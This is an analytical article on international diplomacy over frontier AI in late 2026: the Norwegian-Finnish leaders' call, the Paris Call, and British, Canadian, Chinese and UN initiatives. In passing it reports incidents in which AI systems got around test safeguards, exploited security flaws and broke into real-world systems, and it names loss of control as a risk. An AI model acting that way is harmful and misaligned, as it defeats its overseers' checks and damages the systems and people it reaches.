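On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short call, signed by twenty other leaders, for tighter control of frontier AI. The signatories are the nearest thing yet to a group of lead states on frontier AI, although they have not proposed negotiations. France has since gathered signatures for its own declaration, and Canada, Britain and China each have separate plans.

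### What the leaders asked for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. After a few lines on AI's promise and risks, it mentions recent events in which AI systems got around the safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and broke into real-world systems. The leaders then make three requests, each addressed to a different group:

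- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before a model's release and enough access for qualified outsiders to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and evaluations they can trust.
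- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The first request is addressed to companies, but only governments can fulfill it. A company can test its own models but can't require its competitors to test theirs, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws that would. Tests before release would also miss systems that a company uses only internally.

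Governments could act on the second request almost at once. The sentence about access to expertise also gives poorer countries a reason to sign, which the September call for a moratorium did not.

The third request matters most for a treaty, and it is the weakest. "Explore" commits governments to less than "consider and formulate", the phrase that some delegations wanted instead of "negotiate" in the November talks on autonomous weapons. A government could satisfy the request by commissioning a study. The leaders named no forum, deadline or threshold, and did not say that states would have to stop anything once AI crossed one. "Verification" is a more serious word, because it implies that someone outside the company would check its claims.

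Vague texts have led to treaties at least twice before, each time after a government took a second, riskier step. At Ottawa in 1996, governments promised only to work for a mine ban at the earliest possible date, and Canada's foreign minister then set a date. Austria's 2014 pledge mentioned only a "legal gap", and a mandate to negotiate a nuclear ban followed two years later.

The two leaders described their aim slightly differently, but neither asked for a moratorium. According to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Støre said that companies should develop the most advanced models at a pace that keeps them under control. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or slow AI down, and that he preferred to cooperate.

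### A week of messages

Støre explained his motives before the call existed. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a 16 September story from the news agency NTB, he said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. He found it thought-provoking that the leaders of three of the largest American AI companies were now warning about their own firms. He said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about how politicians should respond.

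Five days later the call was public. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) describe part of what happened in between in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, an article for The Wall Street Journal. Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and by his own account had an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Støre, who spoke to the newspaper from Ottawa, complained that the American president seemed to care only about beating China.

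The landmine campaign had existed for four years when Canada invited governments to Ottawa. These leaders could agree within days mainly because their text required so little of them. Støre's experience may also have helped. He was Norway's foreign minister in 2006, when it invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so he knows how a few states can start a treaty outside the UN. On AI, he has so far asked UN members to explore an institution but has not invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty.

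### How much can campaigners claim?

The company leaders' influence is the best documented, because Støre gave their warnings as his reason for calling other governments. Scientists can also fairly claim some influence, because the signatories wrote in the call that "leading scientists and executives" are warning about the pace of development, and so accepted these warnings as evidence. The security incidents, which the call mentions just before these warnings, probably mattered at least as much. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the description, although the signatories don't name it.

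It is harder to tell whether AI company employees had an effect. The NTB story mentions the appeal that more than a thousand of them had signed and quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. But the reporter included both warnings as background. Støre said he had followed the debate but did not say that either warning had moved him.

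Campaign organisations have a weaker claim to have influenced governments. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines say they have worked with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and some of those diplomats may serve governments that signed. That would show contact, but not that any leader acted on the organisers' advice. The requests also resemble what campaigners wanted, such as independent evaluation, incident reports and thresholds, but some AI companies had asked for much the same things, so the resemblance is little evidence of campaigners' influence.

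Neither the call nor the NTB interview mentions a campaign. This does not rule out a private briefing, since prime ministers seldom credit lobbyists in public. But the landmine campaigners could point to a word that Austria deleted after they objected to it, and AI campaigners have no comparable evidence here. On 24 September, three organisations urged the signatories to open negotiations, but the leaders had already settled the text.

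The most likely explanation is that the incidents and the executives' warnings prompted Støre to act, and that years of work by scientists and campaigners had made those warnings easier to believe. The claim about scientists and campaigners is an inference, and it would be stronger if an official involved in the drafting said where the wording came from.

### Who signed, and when

Early reports give different totals, partly because the list was growing and partly because some counted leaders while others counted countries:

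| Date in September 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 21st | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission |
| 22nd | Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, and the Commission |
| Later in the UN's high-level week | More than 27 heads of state and government |

The first figure comes from the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026). Two of the leaders are from Finland because its prime minister signed too. The second figure comes from *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absent countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentions France's absence in its headline. Some later reports include France, so it may have joined after the launch.

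The call remains open to other leaders. In early December 2026 it was still a political statement, and there was no public sign that any signatory had turned it into a proposal for negotiations.

Twelve of the twenty launch countries are in Europe, counting Türkiye. Kenya and South Africa are the only African ones, and no country in Latin America or the Caribbean signed. The nuclear ban drew much of its support from those regions. The twenty have roughly 15 per cent of the world's economic output but only about 6 per cent of its people. Conjecture's draft agreement for middle powers takes effect when members have 20 per cent of both, so the twenty would fall short. Adding India alone would almost close the gap.

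Some signatories could pressure AI companies without American consent. The Netherlands is home to the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The European Commission helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which foreign companies must follow if they want European customers. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the call, but her signature doesn't commit the EU's 27 member states, only eight of which had signed separately at the launch.

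### Old lead states, present and absent

Some governments have led several disarmament processes, and their diplomats know how to chair a difficult conference or collect votes. This comparison uses the list of 21 September, so some governments missing from it may have signed since.

| Government | Earlier leading roles | Signed at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Started the mine ban process | Yes |
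| Norway | Hosted the final mine ban talks and the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Germany | Hosted mine ban talks in Bonn | Yes |
| South Africa | Chaired the final mine ban talks; co-sponsored the nuclear mandate | Yes |
| Ireland | Co-sponsored the nuclear mandate; one of the seven states on autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Austria | Drafted the mine ban; hosted and co-sponsored on nuclear weapons; one of the seven | No |
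| Mexico | Hosted and co-sponsored on nuclear weapons; one of the seven | No |
| Brazil | Co-sponsored the nuclear mandate; one of the seven | No |
| Nigeria | Co-sponsored the nuclear mandate; hosted the 2026 forum on autonomous weapons | No |
| Costa Rica | Chaired the nuclear ban talks; hosted a conference on autonomous weapons | No |
| Belgium | Banned mines first; hosted mine ban talks in Brussels | No |
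| New Zealand, Panama | Two of the seven | No |

Most of the countries that recur across these campaigns led on landmines. Of the six sponsors of the nuclear mandate, only Ireland and South Africa signed the AI call at its launch. Of the seven states that proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons, only Ireland signed at launch. Austria's absence is the most surprising, because it has worked on landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons.

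The absences don't necessarily show opposition. Støre had only a few days and contacted leaders he knew, whereas Austria, Mexico and Brazil usually work through their disarmament diplomats. Those diplomats deal regularly with ICAN and Stop Killer Robots, neither of which signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A campaign with partners in those three countries could have asked why their governments were missing.

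### Signatories that left other treaties or never joined

Three of the launch countries, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, had recently withdrawn from the mine ban. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its president helped to launch the call. Opponents could fairly ask whether these governments would keep a promise on AI if they thought a rival was gaining an advantage. Defenders could answer that the three countries left because Russia, which had never joined the ban, was using mines nearby. A government with that experience may care more than most about checking on its rivals, and the institution described in the call would allow it to do so.

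Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates never joined the mine ban. Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa are parties to the nuclear ban, but twelve of the other launch countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was on the launch list.

Most of the signatories would therefore run a serious risk by defying the United States over AI. In 2016 Norway voted against negotiating the nuclear ban, as Washington had asked its allies to do. Several NATO members, however, accepted the bans on mines and cluster munitions against American wishes, though the United States had less to lose from those bans than it would from limits on its AI companies.

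### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the next gathering at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), mentions the Norwegian-Finnish text among the efforts it builds on.

Six governments signed the Paris call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September call at its launch. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta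 did not sign.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. They will focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. Both would help a small country's regulator, which has little information beyond what each company reports about itself.

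Signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. What this commitment requires therefore depends on each country's rules. For OpenAI and Anthropic the relevant authorities are American, and the US government has refused to join. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared risk limits, and the Dutch foreign ministry filed it as a "diplomatic statement" (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

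The published versions of the statement differ slightly. The French text lists verification among the areas where participants agreed that tangible results were urgent, but the same sentence in the Canadian text mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. One government may have posted an earlier draft, since Canada describes the statement as still being updated. The difference would matter a good deal in a treaty, because verification would let outsiders check a company's claims.

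Civil society had a more formal role here than in the September call. Four organisations signed: LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio runs; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. Their signatures show that they took part and accepted the result, but not whether or how they influenced the text.

In September, AI Safety Connect and CeSIA, the French group behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, jointly demanded limits on self-improving AI and immediate negotiations. Less than seven weeks later, CeSIA criticised the Paris Call as too weak, while AI Safety Connect signed it even though it included neither demand. AI Safety Connect may have thought that a modest agreement including OpenAI and Anthropic was worth having, which is a reasonable view. But Macron could point to support from safety organisations without meeting their September demands.

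AI companies signed this text, which makes it very different from a weapons treaty. Mine manufacturers did not sign the mine ban, because governments dealt with them through national law. Having the AI companies sign gets around the American government's refusal, at least for promises the companies are willing to make. It also gives the businesses that governments want to control a say in what they will be asked to do.

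### Canada's and Britain's proposals

Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints, Zeff and colleagues report. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Its members agree on standards for banks and other financial firms, which national regulators then put into practice. The standards aren't legally binding, but members review one another's progress.

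If Carney has this model in mind, the body could start work much sooner than a treaty organisation, because parliaments would not have to ratify anything. It could also change its standards as AI improved. But governments could ignore standards they disliked. The Financial Stability Board has also depended on the countries with the largest banks taking part, and an AI version without the United States and China would lack the regulators of most leading developers.

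Canada is an obvious candidate to lead a wider process because it signed both declarations and started the mine ban. But it sells most of its exports to the United States, so it has more to fear from American retaliation over AI than it did over mines.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. After the Paris meeting, Britain still planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Its foreign secretary had told the Security Council much the same.

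Britain was not on the early lists for either declaration, which may be deliberate. A government that wants to mediate between Washington, Beijing and the rest has some reason not to join a group that Washington dislikes. The G20 includes both leading AI powers, so an agreement there would cover most frontier developers. But G20 leaders decide by consensus, so a government that opposes limits on AI could weaken or block the text, as happened with autonomous weapons in the CCW.

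On 12 November, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, signed a statement of intent to strengthen their dialogue on international AI governance and look for ways their countries' initiatives could support each other (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The statement creates no legal obligations. It also covers computing infrastructure and the possible joint development of military AI, which would make the statement hard for many humanitarian campaigners to endorse.

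Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight countries in the region signed the September call at its launch, so Norway could use the Nordic-Baltic meetings to agree on a joint position. On 13 November, Norway appointed a fast-working expert group to assess what AI means for the country's basic security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026).

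On the day of the launch, an interviewer asked Micaelsen what an appeal could change. He called the question fair but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic means available when a few companies in a few countries controlled the research.

### China's organisation and the children's coalition

China has promoted a separate grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which dates from July 2026. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai a year earlier and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. The offer appeals to the many governments that rank capacity-building above safety. The organisation is less useful to campaigners who want limits on frontier AI, because a cooperation body can spread the technology without restraining the most advanced developers.

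China's organisation still gives it a reason to resist a framework designed in Oslo, Ottawa or Paris. China's ambassador warned the Security Council against cliques, and a group made up largely of American allies could look like a clique. The Norwegian-Finnish text does not prevent signatories from also working with China's organisation. Kazakhstan, Kenya or South Africa might carry proposals between the two groups more easily than a NATO member could.

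The 5Rights Foundation coordinates a coalition on children and AI, which is easier to assemble but can do less. Civil society leads it entirely, and its members agree on a list of requests, which campaigners on frontier AI have not yet done. But the members would still need a government to bring those requests into a negotiation, and protecting children from harmful products would not address most of the dangers of frontier AI.

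### Guterres sets a deadline

None of these groupings has a draft agreement to limit frontier AI, a public mandate to negotiate one, a chair for such talks or a date to begin them. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, but the group has not agreed to negotiate on the subject. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance next meets in May 2027, also without a negotiating mandate.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, supported by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He made the call in connection with a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. A "framework" could be a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or a set of voluntary standards, so governments could produce very different things and still claim to have met the deadline.

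A Secretary-General can't open treaty negotiations on his own authority. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor could drop the request or give it a lower priority. The request is still more useful to campaigners than a deadline they set themselves, because they can ask every foreign ministry how it plans to respond to the UN's highest official.

A majority in the General Assembly could turn the request into a negotiating mandate without American or Chinese consent. The Assembly approved the nuclear mandate with 113 votes. In September, the Norwegian-Finnish call had the support of more than 27 heads of state and government, about a quarter of that number, and some of them might not vote for negotiations. Its sponsors would need many more votes from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and could probably win them only by offering something more definite on access to AI than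 one sentence about expertise.
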